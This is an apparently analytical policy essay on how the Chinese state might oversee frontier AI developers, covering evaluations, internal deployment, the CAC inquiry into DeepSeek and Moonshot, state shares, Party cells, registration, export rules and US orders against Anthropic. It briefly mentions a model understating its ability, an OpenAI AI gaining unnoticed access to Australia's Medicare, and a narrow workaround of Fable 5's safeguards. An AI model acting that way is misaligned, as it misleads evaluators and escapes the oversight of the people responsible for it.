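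American evaluations so far give Beijing little cause for alarm. An earlier CAISI evaluation found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost and security. In November 2025 CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the American leaders. Kimi K3 did better in July 2026, scoring 32% in the joint cyber assessment against 24% for Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Yet on 41 tasks involving flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, K3 never got the target to run arbitrary code. TechInformed reports that the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20 tasks, though the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards.

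All of these figures describe models the companies released. A developer or a model may also understate the model's ability, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

A Chinese agency with the weights could improve on the foreign tests in one respect, by building a replica of its own network and having the model attack it while the agency's own staff defend it. The computing for ten attempts of 100 million tokens each would cost at most $3,480, at the $3.48 per million output tokens that CAISI lists for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

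People who can build realistic exercises are harder to find, and they have to keep building new ones. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend. AISI does not know whether this was a lasting change or a single jump, but either way an exercise that no model can complete may be useless a few months later.

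### Models that stay inside the company

Every test described so far depends on the developer publishing a model or giving evaluators access to it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies may keep some of the most advanced systems in-house for their entire working lives, for commercial reasons. Research is the scarcest and most valuable labour in an AI company, so a model that can automate it may be worth more in-house than on sale. A leading company could use such a model to extend its lead, and secrecy would leave its competitors unsure what it had.

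Stix and colleagues also examined more than 20 American and European legal texts, some in force and some proposed, and found that "deploy" in most of them could be read to include use inside the company. Chinese regulators have less room for interpretation, because the 2023 measures expressly exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer could therefore run a system much stronger than its public one for months without breaching any duty to register it.

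The security services have broader powers to demand cooperation, but someone would first have to suspect that there was a reason to use them. They do have some clues that don't come from the company. A large training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, and the Chinese state controls the grid and many of the data centres. These clues show the scale of a firm's effort, so the security services could miss a firm that had found a better way to train its models without using more power.

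Even the company may not know what its own AI has done. OpenAI's AI gained access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI became aware of this in August, between 44 and 74 days later. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

Beijing has far more power over a developer in Hangzhou than Canberra has over one in San Francisco, and could set a strict deadline for reporting such incidents. But a deadline would shorten only the second delay, between the company noticing an incident and reporting it. Officials could not have learned of the access by questioning OpenAI's managers before the company noticed it. To shorten the first delay, the state would need its own monitoring inside the company, or would have to make the company watch its AI more closely.

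Stix and colleagues recommend that developers write up a system's abilities and safety measures before using it internally, and share the write-up with selected staff and government agencies. Companies might agree in exchange for energy and help with security. Chinese planners could offer that bargain more easily than most governments, since they already decide where much of the electricity and data-centre capacity goes. But the write-up would be the company's own account of its model, and officials would need access to the weights to check it.

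### The inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot

An episode in September 2026 suggests how the CAC finds out what a developer has been doing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, accuses seven Chinese companies of illicit distillation, meaning that they secretly used Claude's answers to train their own models. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly also passed their own customers' requests to Claude. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period and showed customers Claude's replies as if Kimi had written them.

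Some of those customers were close to the Chinese state. Anthropic believes one Moonshot user was probably linked to the People's Liberation Army. This person submitted records from surveillance cameras in Chengdu and asked whether an individual was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek allegedly relayed requests from engineers who were building a case-management system for a city's police. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot inspect the logs behind its account.

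The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* then reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that the CAC was investigating the two companies. The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* relays that the regulator sent officials to their offices to interview senior executives and staff. The regulator was reportedly examining whether sensitive police, military and state-company data had reached American models, according to Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims*.

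Both of these accounts repeat The Information's reporting, so they do not confirm it. Stan (2026) wrote in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* on 22 September that her outlet had not verified the story, that neither company had commented publicly and that no penalty had been decided. The inquiry is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from one outlet's unnamed sources.

If the report is accurate, the CAC was looking for leaks and had little interest in the models' abilities. One of The Information's reporters, quoted by Stan, says the CAC summoned all seven companies and then focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples in Anthropic's report. The CAC did not focus on Alibaba, although Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, compared with about 23 million to Moonshot and 12 million to DeepSeek.

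The CAC had people in both offices within 12 days of Anthropic's publication, and it needed no court order to send them. Few regulators elsewhere could act as quickly. But the relaying that Anthropic describes took place between May and July, and the reported inquiry began only after a foreign company made this public. The security services may have known earlier and kept quiet. If they did not know, soldiers and police used a domestic chatbot for weeks without anyone in government realising that an American model was answering some of their questions.

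Evaluators could make the same mistake. If they sent questions to Moonshot's own service during those ten days, they might have received some of Claude's answers and credited them to Kimi. They can rule this out by running the weights on their own machines, as CAISI did with V4 Pro.

The allegations, if true, are also evidence that the accused developer had no secret model well ahead of Claude in the summer of 2026. With such a model, it would have had little reason to copy Claude's reasoning through thousands of fake accounts.

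For everything else, the officials seem to have relied on interviews, and they would learn much less that way at a company where AI agents did most of the engineering.

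## State shares, board seats and Party cells

The Party-state can learn about a company from people inside it, without sending officials to question its managers. It can buy shares and appoint a director, and it can organise the Party members on the staff. Both methods need few resources and work while the company is still on good terms with the government. But they give the state information about the company more than control over it, so their value against a firm with decisive AI capability depends on how much a director or Party member could learn.

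### How a golden share works

The China Internet Investment Fund, which the CAC and the Ministry of Finance set up, holds several of the best-known golden shares, typically through small companies created for the purpose and sometimes co-owned by other state bodies. Each company usually buys 1% of one of a firm's subsidiaries. Weibo, a social media company, has to disclose the terms of its golden share because its stock trades in New York. According to its annual reports, in April 2020 a state investor paid 10.7 million yuan (about $1.5 million) for 1% of the subsidiary that runs its platform in China. In return, the investor could appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors and veto certain decisions about content and future fundraising.

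A veto gives the state more power than a board seat. On a board of three, the other two directors can outvote the state's director on any ordinary question. A veto means the subsidiary needs the state's consent to approve certain matters, usually listed in its articles of association. The state can block a decision on these matters, but it can't force the company to make one.

ByteDance accepted a similar arrangement in April 2021. A company belonging to three state bodies, including the internet fund, took 1% of Beijing ByteDance Technology and appointed Wu Shugang, a CAC official, to one of that firm's three board seats. The Financial Times reported in January 2023 that his rights covered business strategy, investment plans, the appointment of top executives and content on the group's Chinese platforms. That month, a company linked to the fund took 1% of Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology,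 an Alibaba subsidiary, and a new director joined its board. The newspaper linked that purchase to Alibaba's video site Youku and its web browser, UCWeb.

These shares are in subsidiaries, so they leave out much of each group. Beijing ByteDance Technology, since renamed, held licences for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and for the news app Toutiao. ByteDance's parent company is in the Cayman Islands, and the state has no known seat on its board. Another ByteDance company, Beijing Chuntian Zhiyun Technology, publishes the Doubao chatbot. Alibaba's Qwen models come from its cloud business rather than from the Guangzhou subsidiary. A state director can ask about these other companies but has no vote in them. The shares' limited reach is unsurprising, since the state bought them to influence what people read and watch.

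There is little evidence that state directors have changed major decisions, partly because companies don't publish board votes. Officials won ByteDance's best-known concession before the company had a state director. The Wall Street Journal reported that in March 2021, a month before the state bought its 1% stake, ByteDance shelved plans for a foreign listing after officials told it to deal with data-security risks.

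### DeepSeek's first funding round

DeepSeek is the most important recent case because it builds frontier models and took no outside money until 2026. In April, before letting outside investors in, Liang Wenfeng raised his direct stake from 1% to 34%, which left him with 100% of the votes, including those held through the partnership he controlled, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek增資 創辦人梁文鋒持股從1％飆至34％*.

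DeepSeek's first funding round closed in June and raised about 51 billion yuan, of which Liang supplied about 20 billion. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, citing The Information, reports that investors put their money into a limited partnership that Liang manages, rather than into DeepSeek. They received no votes and could not sell for five years. The one exception was the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which invested in DeepSeek directly, received votes and had no lock-up. The Ministry of Finance administers the fund, according to The Edge Singapore.

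The fund's stake is tiny. 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, puts its contribution at about 980 million yuan. The best public evidence on the price is a stock-exchange filing by a luggage maker, which AsiaOne describes. A fund in which the luggage maker had invested paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265% of DeepSeek, so the whole company was worth 2.9 / 0.008265, or about 351 billion yuan. The national fund's share is therefore

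0.98 / 351 = 0.0028, or 0.28%.

The filing did not say whether the purchase involved new or existing shares, so its valuation could differ from the official one. But company registration records give the same result for the stake. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) reports that the fund directly holds about 0.28% of DeepSeek's operating company and the investors' partnership holds about 8.52%. At a valuation of 351 billion yuan, the partnership's stake is worth about 30 billion, which matches the 51 billion minus the contributions from Liang and the fund.

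The records confirm that the fund bought its shares directly and that the others bought theirs through the partnership. They do not confirm the voting terms or the lock-up, which The Information reported. Reuters could not verify that report, and DeepSeek has never announced the round.

### Far more state money, almost no extra votes

State-owned investors supplied 27% of the 105.5 billion yuan DeepSeek raised in its second funding round, which closed in October, up from 2% in the first round. These figures come from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, as reported in 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). American investors could not take part because Washington has barred them from backing Chinese AI companies since January 2025, as Lazarus (2026) notes in *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*.

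The registration records support both percentages. The national fund's 980 million yuan is 1.9% of the first round's 51 billion. For the second round, *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) lists what each investor put into a new partnership. China Mobile, China Telecom, the investment bank CITIC Securities, and vehicles linked to China Life and the investment bank CICC account for 24.9% of the partnership's capital. An investment firm linked to the state-owned chipmaker SMIC adds 1.6%. With another billion yuan that the national fund reportedly invested, state money comes to about 27% of the round.

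Nearly all of this money came without votes. 郑 reports that the second round kept investment separate from voting rights. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地* (刘, 2026) reports that the new partnership's managing partner is a company 99% owned by Liang. State investors in the partnership paid about 28 billion yuan for an indirect, non-voting 4.6% stake in DeepSeek. The national fund has a vote, although it has paid less than 2 billion yuan.

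The fund seems to have bought more shares directly. IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* reports that DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 16.447 million yuan to 19.919 million. The new shares now make up 17.43% of the company, but the new partnership holds only 17.265%, so someone else must have received the other 0.16%. At the reported valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, that stake would cost about 1 billion yuan, the same sum the fund reportedly invested. If the fund bought it, the fund now holds about 0.39% of DeepSeek.

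| Holder | After the first round | After the second round |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and the partnership he controlled before the funding | 91.2% | 75.3% |
| Partnerships for outside investors, which Liang manages | 8.5% | 24.3% |
| National AI fund | 0.28% | about 0.39% |

If votes follow registered capital, Liang controls about 99.6% of them, although IT之家 puts his own economic stake at 67.42%. Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes to amend the articles, raise capital, merge or dissolve a limited liability company. The state fund can't block any of these with 0.39%. It would need more than a third of the votes, which would cost over 200 billion yuan at the latest valuation, while a clause in the articles giving it a veto would cost almost nothing.

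No published account reports such a clause. ciw.news' *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* argues that the arrangement is a new template for Chinese AI and says Beijing got the only outside "seat". But the reports it cites describe voting rights, and none mentions a state director on DeepSeek's board. The newsletter also says Liang kept roughly 84% control after the round, but that figure is his economic stake in April, before any outside money arrived.

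The terms may have changed since. According to IT之家's *DeepSeek 关联公司新增增值电信业务*, DeepSeek filed new articles of association on 24 November, the same day it changed its investors again and added telecoms services to its registered business. The new articles are not public. They could contain a veto, as could a private agreement with the fund, so the fund's small stake does not prove that the state has no special rights.

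DeepSeek already had a lot of bargaining power when it chose its investors. 杨 reports that it vetted them, gave them little information and told those who asked for better terms that there was almost no room to negotiate. One state-owned investor stayed out because its own rules barred this kind of structure. The others accepted conditions that few large investors would normally accept. They may have cared mainly about the financial return, or they may have assumed that the state had other ways to make DeepSeek cooperate. The second explanation seems likely for at least some of them. China Mobile and China Telecom, for example, run networks and data centres that an AI company may need, so their power to refuse service could give them more influence than their votes.

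The fund also has a stake in only one of Liang's companies. That company had 46 insured employees in 2025, according to 东方财富网's *杭州深度求索人工智能基础技术研究有限公司3年增资15倍* (2026), but DeepSeek's technical papers credit well over a hundred people, so other companies probably employ many of its researchers. Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, built the computing clusters on which DeepSeek trained its early models, and the national fund is not known to own any of High-Flyer. It is not public which company holds the model weights.

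### What Party cells do

The Party can have a cell in a company without the state buying shares. Its constitution requires any workplace with three or more full Party members to form a Party organisation, and China's Company Law obliges companies to provide the conditions for the organisation's activities. The cell holds study sessions, recruits members, works with the trade union and answers to a higher Party committee, usually that of the district or industrial park.

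A Party organisation's formal powers depend on who owns the company. In a state-owned enterprise, it discusses and decides major questions, and its secretary usually chairs the board. In a private firm, the Party constitution gives it the weaker role of guiding and supervising the company's compliance with the law and promoting the company's healthy development. It has no right to approve the firm's budget or products.

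The most quoted figure on how common cells are comes from the Party's Organisation Department, which reported that 1.88 million non-state enterprises, or 73.1% of the total, had Party organisations at the end of 2017. That implies a total of about 2.6 million enterprises, but China had about 27 million registered private companies at the time, so the share of all private companies was about 7%. The smaller total presumably leaves out most firms too small to have three Party members. Among the 500 largest private companies, more than 90% had a Party organisation, according to the All-China Federation of Industry and Commerce, a state-backed business association. A leading AI developer is therefore very likely to have one.

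A private firm can have a Party cell without being influenced by it. Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin and Curtis Milhaupt, in *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?* (2021), studied the articles of association of companies listed in China between 2015 and 2018, when the Party was pressing state-owned enterprises to write its role into them. Most state-owned companies did so, but only about 6% of private ones did. In September 2020 Ye Qing, a vice-chairman of the business federation, proposed that Party organisations in private firms should have a say in personnel decisions, which suggests that they generally did not have one already.

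ByteDance had a Party committee by 2017, but in April 2018 regulators still ordered it to close Neihan Duanzi, a popular joke-sharing app, because of vulgar content. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised publicly and promised to strengthen Party work and increase the number of content moderators from 6,000 to 10,000. The regulators' order forced these changes, including the promise of a larger role for the Party committee.

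A Party cell has more influence when its secretary also holds a senior job. ByteDance's Party secretary was also its editor-in-chief, so he could affect what the platforms showed. But in many private firms the secretary is an executive whom the founder chose, or even the founder. Such a secretary can pass the Party's wishes on to management, but an executive may be reluctant to report on the founder who decides his pay.

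Yintao Yu, a former ByteDance engineering executive, alleged in a 2023 California court filing that members of the company's Party committee had a special credential giving them access to all its data, including that of users in Hong Kong. ByteDance denied the claim, and no court has upheld it. If true, it would matter more than any share purchase, because a Party committee with such a credential at an AI developer might be able to copy the model weights.

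### What a director or a cell can see

Suppose a developer with a state director has trained a model that is far better than anything it has released. The director will probably know that the company spent a great deal on computing, because the accounts show it. When he asks why, the managers can truthfully reply that they are preparing the next public model, without mentioning that the current version already writes most of the company's software and is very good at breaking into networks. Unless the director knows which question to ask, he won't learn what the model can do, even if the papers he receives are accurate.

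The state-appointed director's vote is not much use either, because boards vote on things like new shares, mergers and senior appointments. An engineer can put a model into use inside the company just by giving some colleagues or AI agents permission to use it, and a veto on content or fundraising would not apply. The state could ask for a broader veto covering large training runs, internal deployment and any transfer of weights. The company would then have to put these decisions to the board, but the director would still depend on the company's managers to tell him when one was due.

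A state director also lacks the practical means to act. He does not have the server passwords or control the electricity, and he could not run the model elsewhere even if someone gave him the weights. The board can order a manager to hand something over, but if the manager refuses, the board has to replace him or go to court. At DeepSeek, Liang's votes would decide who replaced the manager. So if the majority does not cooperate, a state director needs help from officials outside the company, such as the police or a regulator.

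Chinese law gives any direct shareholder in a limited liability company a right, which managers cannot easily take away, to read and copy its board resolutions and financial reports and to ask to inspect its account books. Since July 2024 this right has extended to wholly owned subsidiaries. As a direct shareholder, the national AI fund therefore has a legal way to check DeepSeek's spending that Tencent, which invested through the partnership, lacks. The company can refuse to open its books if it has reasonable grounds to suspect an improper purpose, but refusing a government fund would attract attention.

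DeepSeek's planned listing would weaken this right. DeepSeek would have to become a joint-stock company before listing in Shanghai, and only shareholders who have held at least 3% of such a company for 180 days can ask to see its account books, unless its articles set a lower threshold. The fund holds about an eighth of that. But DeepSeek would have to publish audited accounts and a prospectus. CITIC Securities, a state-owned bank that is also an investor, is advising on the listing, according to Mint's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek raises $15 billion ahead of potential IPO*. It would have to examine the business in detail. The state would therefore learn more about the company's finances, though probably not much about an unreleased model.

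### Early warning

The best defence of these posts is that their holders are meant to notice trouble early enough for someone else to act, not to overpower the company. A director who sees the computing budget triple can alert the CAC, which can send inspectors. A Party member who works on the model knows things that never reach the board. Lying to a state director is also risky, because if he finds out, the government has an obvious reason to punish the company.

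Officials would probably hear much of what a founder told his shareholders, because investors already leak. In July 2026 DeepSeek temporarily suspended its second funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of what he had told investors in the first, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek suspends fundraising after founder’s alleged US-China AI comments go viral*. The reports concerned an unauthenticated transcript in which he supposedly spoke about China's dependence on Nvidia chips and its lag behind the United States. But a founder can respond to leaks by telling investors less, which may be one reason why participants in the second round received so little material.

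DeepSeek allegedly relayed customers' requests to Claude in the summer of 2026. The state's existing posts gave no visible warning, although the national AI fund became a shareholder during those months. This is only weak evidence that such posts can't give early warning, because the fund had just invested and had little reason to check where customers' requests went. But it suggests that a shareholder concerned with finance will miss some problems that matter to the security services.

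Party cells are probably better placed to give such a warning, because their members work throughout the company. Their usefulness depends on how many people know the secret. Suppose that each person who knows about a hidden model has an independent chance q of telling the authorities. The chance that at least one of n people tells them is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each person who knows a secret has an independent 10% chance of revealing it, a secret known to 50 people gets out 99.5% of the time. With 20 people the figure is 88%, and with five it is 41%. An active Party cell that raised each person's chance to 20% would increase the figure for five people to 67%, so it makes the most difference when the group is small. The 10% and 20% values are illustrative, and people do not decide independently, since one engineer may keep quiet because the others do.

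The calculation also shows how much the state would lose if AI agents replaced most of the researchers. Training a leading model now takes dozens of people. With agents doing most of the work, the founder could limit the secret to a handful of people and choose them for their loyalty to him, which would also lower q. This could happen well before the company could outhack a ministry. A Party cell might still have hundreds of members in sales, legal and customer service, none of whom would know the model existed.

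## Licences, stop orders and the state's dependence on the model

An official who controls a company's permission to operate doesn't need an informant on its staff, because he can withhold permission on suspicion alone and leave the company to prove him wrong while it loses customers. But the threat is weaker against a company whose money or power comes from activities that need no permission, and officials will hesitate to use it if their own ministries depend on the model.

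### Registering a chatbot

The CAC and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures on generative AI services in July 2023. The rules apply to services that produce text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register. Regulators treat almost every general-purpose chatbot as such a service.

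The company's staff first check samples of the training data, test the model with a bank of questions, mostly to see whether it produces forbidden content, and write a report. The company sends the report to the provincial office of the CAC, together with the question bank, its list of blocked keywords, its user agreement and its instructions for the people who label training data. Provincial officials then try the model through a test account and may ask for changes. Once satisfied, they forward the file to the CAC in Beijing, which does its own review and issues a registration number that the company must display in its product. The company must also enter the service's algorithm in a separate registry within ten working days of launch. By the end of 2024 the CAC had registered 302 services.

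A business that builds an app on somebody else's registered model goes through a shorter procedure with the provincial office, so many public apps depend on one developer's registration. If the CAC cancelled that registration, each app would probably have to find another model or close.

App stores help enforce registration. Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese store shortly before the Measures took effect on 15 August 2023. Officials can also warn a registered provider, order it to correct a fault, and suspend the service if the breach is serious or the provider refuses. In 2024 the internet regulator in Jiulongpo, a district of Chongqing, made a small AI writing site switch off its text generator for 15 days because it had produced illegal content.

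The CAC's action against Didi, the ride-hailing company, is a better guide to what a large firm would face. In July 2021, days after Didi listed its shares in New York, the regulator told app stores to remove its app and barred it from signing up new users. The ban on new users lasted until January 2023, and Didi also paid a fine of about 8 billion yuan. Existing customers could still hail cars, so the CAC punished the company by stopping its growth without cutting off the passengers and drivers who already relied on it.

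A similar order would hurt Moonshot more than ByteDance, because Moonshot depends on its models and wants to sell shares, while ByteDance earns most of its money from advertising and shopping. Users of either company's chatbot could switch to a competitor's the same day, and some would not come back.

### Uses that need no registration

Because private use is exempt, Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer, could use an unreleased DeepSeek model to choose its trades and spend the profits on training the next one, without either company having to tell the CAC. A developer could also use its model to design chips or drugs and sell only the results.

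Other regulators would see some of this. In February 2024 the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges suspended Lingjun, another quantitative fund, from trading for three days after it sold 2.57 billion yuan of shares within a minute. The exchanges caught Lingjun because its orders went through their systems and moved the market. A fund with better forecasts could earn more while trading less conspicuously, and chip design sales don't go through a comparable system.

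| Use of the model | Permission needed in China | What officials can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Registration with the CAC | The service, within hours |
| Other companies' public apps | Registration of the model and of each app | The apps, until they change model |
| Publishing weights | Possibly export registration since October 2026; a draft rule would require licences for the largest models | Future releases, but not copies that people have already downloaded |
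| Trading or product design by the developer | None for the model | Particular trades or products, if another regulator notices them |
| Research inside the company | None | Nothing, unless officials enter the company |

Most developers cannot yet support themselves through private uses alone. DeepSeek's new investors will presumably want a large public business in return for their money. But High-Flyer funded the company until 2026, which showed that a frontier developer can operate for some years without customers. If AI labour made private uses much more profitable, a firm like DeepSeek would lose little by being refused registration. That could happen long before its systems could outmatch a ministry.

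### Curbs on foreign access

Officials have begun to extend their control from public services to model weights. The Ministry of Commerce led talks on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, reported in July 2026, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*, which relays Reuters' reporting. The restrictions discussed would have covered both closed and open-weight models. Officials also proposed punishing the theft or leaking of AI technology under national security law, and limiting who could invest in AI start-ups. Two of Reuters' sources said officials feared the United States would use Mythos to find flaws in Chinese software.

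The ministry published a draft rule on 16 October. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), developers would need a licence to export the weights, source code or training methods of any model that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on a public measure. The largest Chinese training runs so far used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a fifth of the threshold. But four Chinese models already exceed two trillion parameters, among them Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max.

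Under the draft export controls, foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026). The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft also excludes technology that is already public, and that the government promises streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. The list was still a draft on 20 November, but exporters already had to register transfers with the ministry, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

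The licence would give the ministry leverage over developers that want programmers around the world to build on their models. But a developer seeking an advantage over its own government would keep its best weights secret anyway, so refusing it a licence would not harm it.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

No Chinese regulator is known to have ordered a leading developer to withdraw a frontier model, so the clearest test comes from the United States. Anthropic introduced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says US Has Lifted Fable 5 AI Model Ban*. Both use the same underlying model, but Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against its use for hacking and offered Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards removed, to a smaller group.

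Three days later, at 5:21 in the afternoon, the company received an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for all customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported the shutdown at 12:25 the next morning, about seven hours after the order arrived.

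Anthropic might have been able to challenge the order in court. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites legal commentators who thought that the US government had never before enforced export controls against access to a running model, and that foreigners' remote use of American software had not generally counted as an export. Anthropic was already suing the government over a separate ban on its products. It still obeyed the order at once, while saying publicly that the order was a mistake.

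The company had little to gain by refusing and a lot to lose. Anyone who wilfully breaks American export control law can go to prison for up to 20 years. The company's other models stayed on sale, it had just filed confidentially for a share listing, and its last funding round had valued it at $965 billion. In the earlier model of defiance, the prize V was hardly larger than the benefit of complying, B, because a successful refusal would only have added a few weeks' sales of two models. If B is 100, V is 102 and the punishment C is 200, defiance is worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeds 300/302, or 99.3%. These numbers are again illustrative, but the threshold would stay close to 100% whenever the gain from refusing was modest.

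The officials did not need to understand the model very well. Anthropic says their letter gave no details and that they offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company also says other public models could find the same software flaws. It had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but by its account the government's concern rested on one technique rather than a full measurement of the model's abilities. This is encouraging for a state whose evaluators lag behind its developers, because it can stop a service on limited evidence.

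The order would have done much less to a company that drew its strength from using its models internally. By Anthropic's account, the directive barred foreigners from using either model but left American employees free to use both. A second letter on 26 June let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Beijing could write a broader order covering all internal use, but officials could check compliance only by getting into the company's computers or hearing from its staff, whereas anyone can open an app to see whether a company has withdrawn a chatbot.

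The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* attributes this to security commitments that Anthropic had made. The order therefore gained the government something, but it also interrupted businesses that had built the models into their work, and the French president warned that European governments could not rely on models that Washington might switch off overnight. Officials could tolerate this partly because most customers had used the models for only three days and could go back to older ones. A model that had been running hospitals and power grids for three years would have been much harder to withdraw.

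### Official users of DeepSeek

Chinese officials began installing DeepSeek's models within weeks of the company releasing R1 in January 2025. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, put R1 on its government network that February. Futian, another Shenzhen district, introduced 70 "digital employees" built on DeepSeek, which check the format of documents and sort residents' requests, among other tasks. At least 300 hospitals had begun using DeepSeek's models by the spring, according to an article in the medical journal *JAMA*.

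The armed forces then showed interest in DeepSeek too. In October 2025 Reuters reported seeing a dozen tenders from army bodies that year that mentioned DeepSeek, and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had shown a vehicle that used DeepSeek to carry out combat-support tasks on its own at 50 kilometres an hour. Tenders and demonstrations are weak evidence that soldiers rely on the technology, but they do show that DeepSeek was the supplier the army considered first.

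Many of these bodies depend on DeepSeek's model but not on the company. Because R1's weights are public, a district or hospital can run the model on its own servers or a contractor's. If the CAC closed DeepSeek's chatbot, Longgang's copy would still work. Stopping the company would deprive these users of better versions later, but they might not miss them for months.

People did most of the reported tasks until recently, so a hospital that lost its model could still ask its doctors. This fallback disappears as officials retire, new recruits never learn the work and departments plan their budgets around the software, so switching a model off will probably become more disruptive for years after a ministry adopts it, even if the model does not improve.

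### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had to deal with a supplier that refused its terms. The department had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 and awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That autumn it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

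On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", said that he had many other vendors to choose from, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the department or anyone affiliated with it. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The second threat implied that the military couldn't do without Claude, contradicting the first.

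Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and on 3 March Hegseth made the formal determination. The department then gave itself 180 days to remove the company's products from its systems, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Anthropic pointed out in court that the department wanted it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it, as Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. In September the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, so it had taken about half a year to replace a supplier it had built into classified work.

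The courts have disagreed about whether the ban was lawful. On 27 August the California court held that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism of the government. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

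The litigation also established that a supplier has little control over a model once it has delivered it. Anthropic could not access the copies on military systems, see how the department used them or enforce its terms by technical means, and the government eventually conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Anthropic's influence came from the contract and from its training of Claude, and the appeals court relied on the training. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the department considered authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Katsas accepted that the company's intentions might be noble but found them irrelevant. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that the law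 covered only hostile or deceptive conduct.

Whatever the law means, the majority had a point about the power a vendor can hold. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor able to withhold, alter or attach conditions to critical technology can put operations at risk without meaning any harm. Chinese commanders have the same reason to worry about a supplier that trains the army's models.

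But Anthropic's open refusal is a poor guide to what a Chinese developer would do. American courts heard the company's case, and it could afford to lose the Pentagon's business, since its valuation reportedly rose above $900 billion after the ban. A Chinese founder who publicly refused the army could not expect protection or investors. He would more likely sign whatever contract the army offered and decide later how good a model to deliver. The army would notice that he had delivered a weaker model only if it knew what his best one could do.

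### Switching to a rival or an old copy

Beijing could deal with a difficult supplier as the Pentagon did, by buying from someone else. All five leading developers now make models that can do most office work, and none is known to be far ahead of the others, so the state could lose any one of them without great harm.

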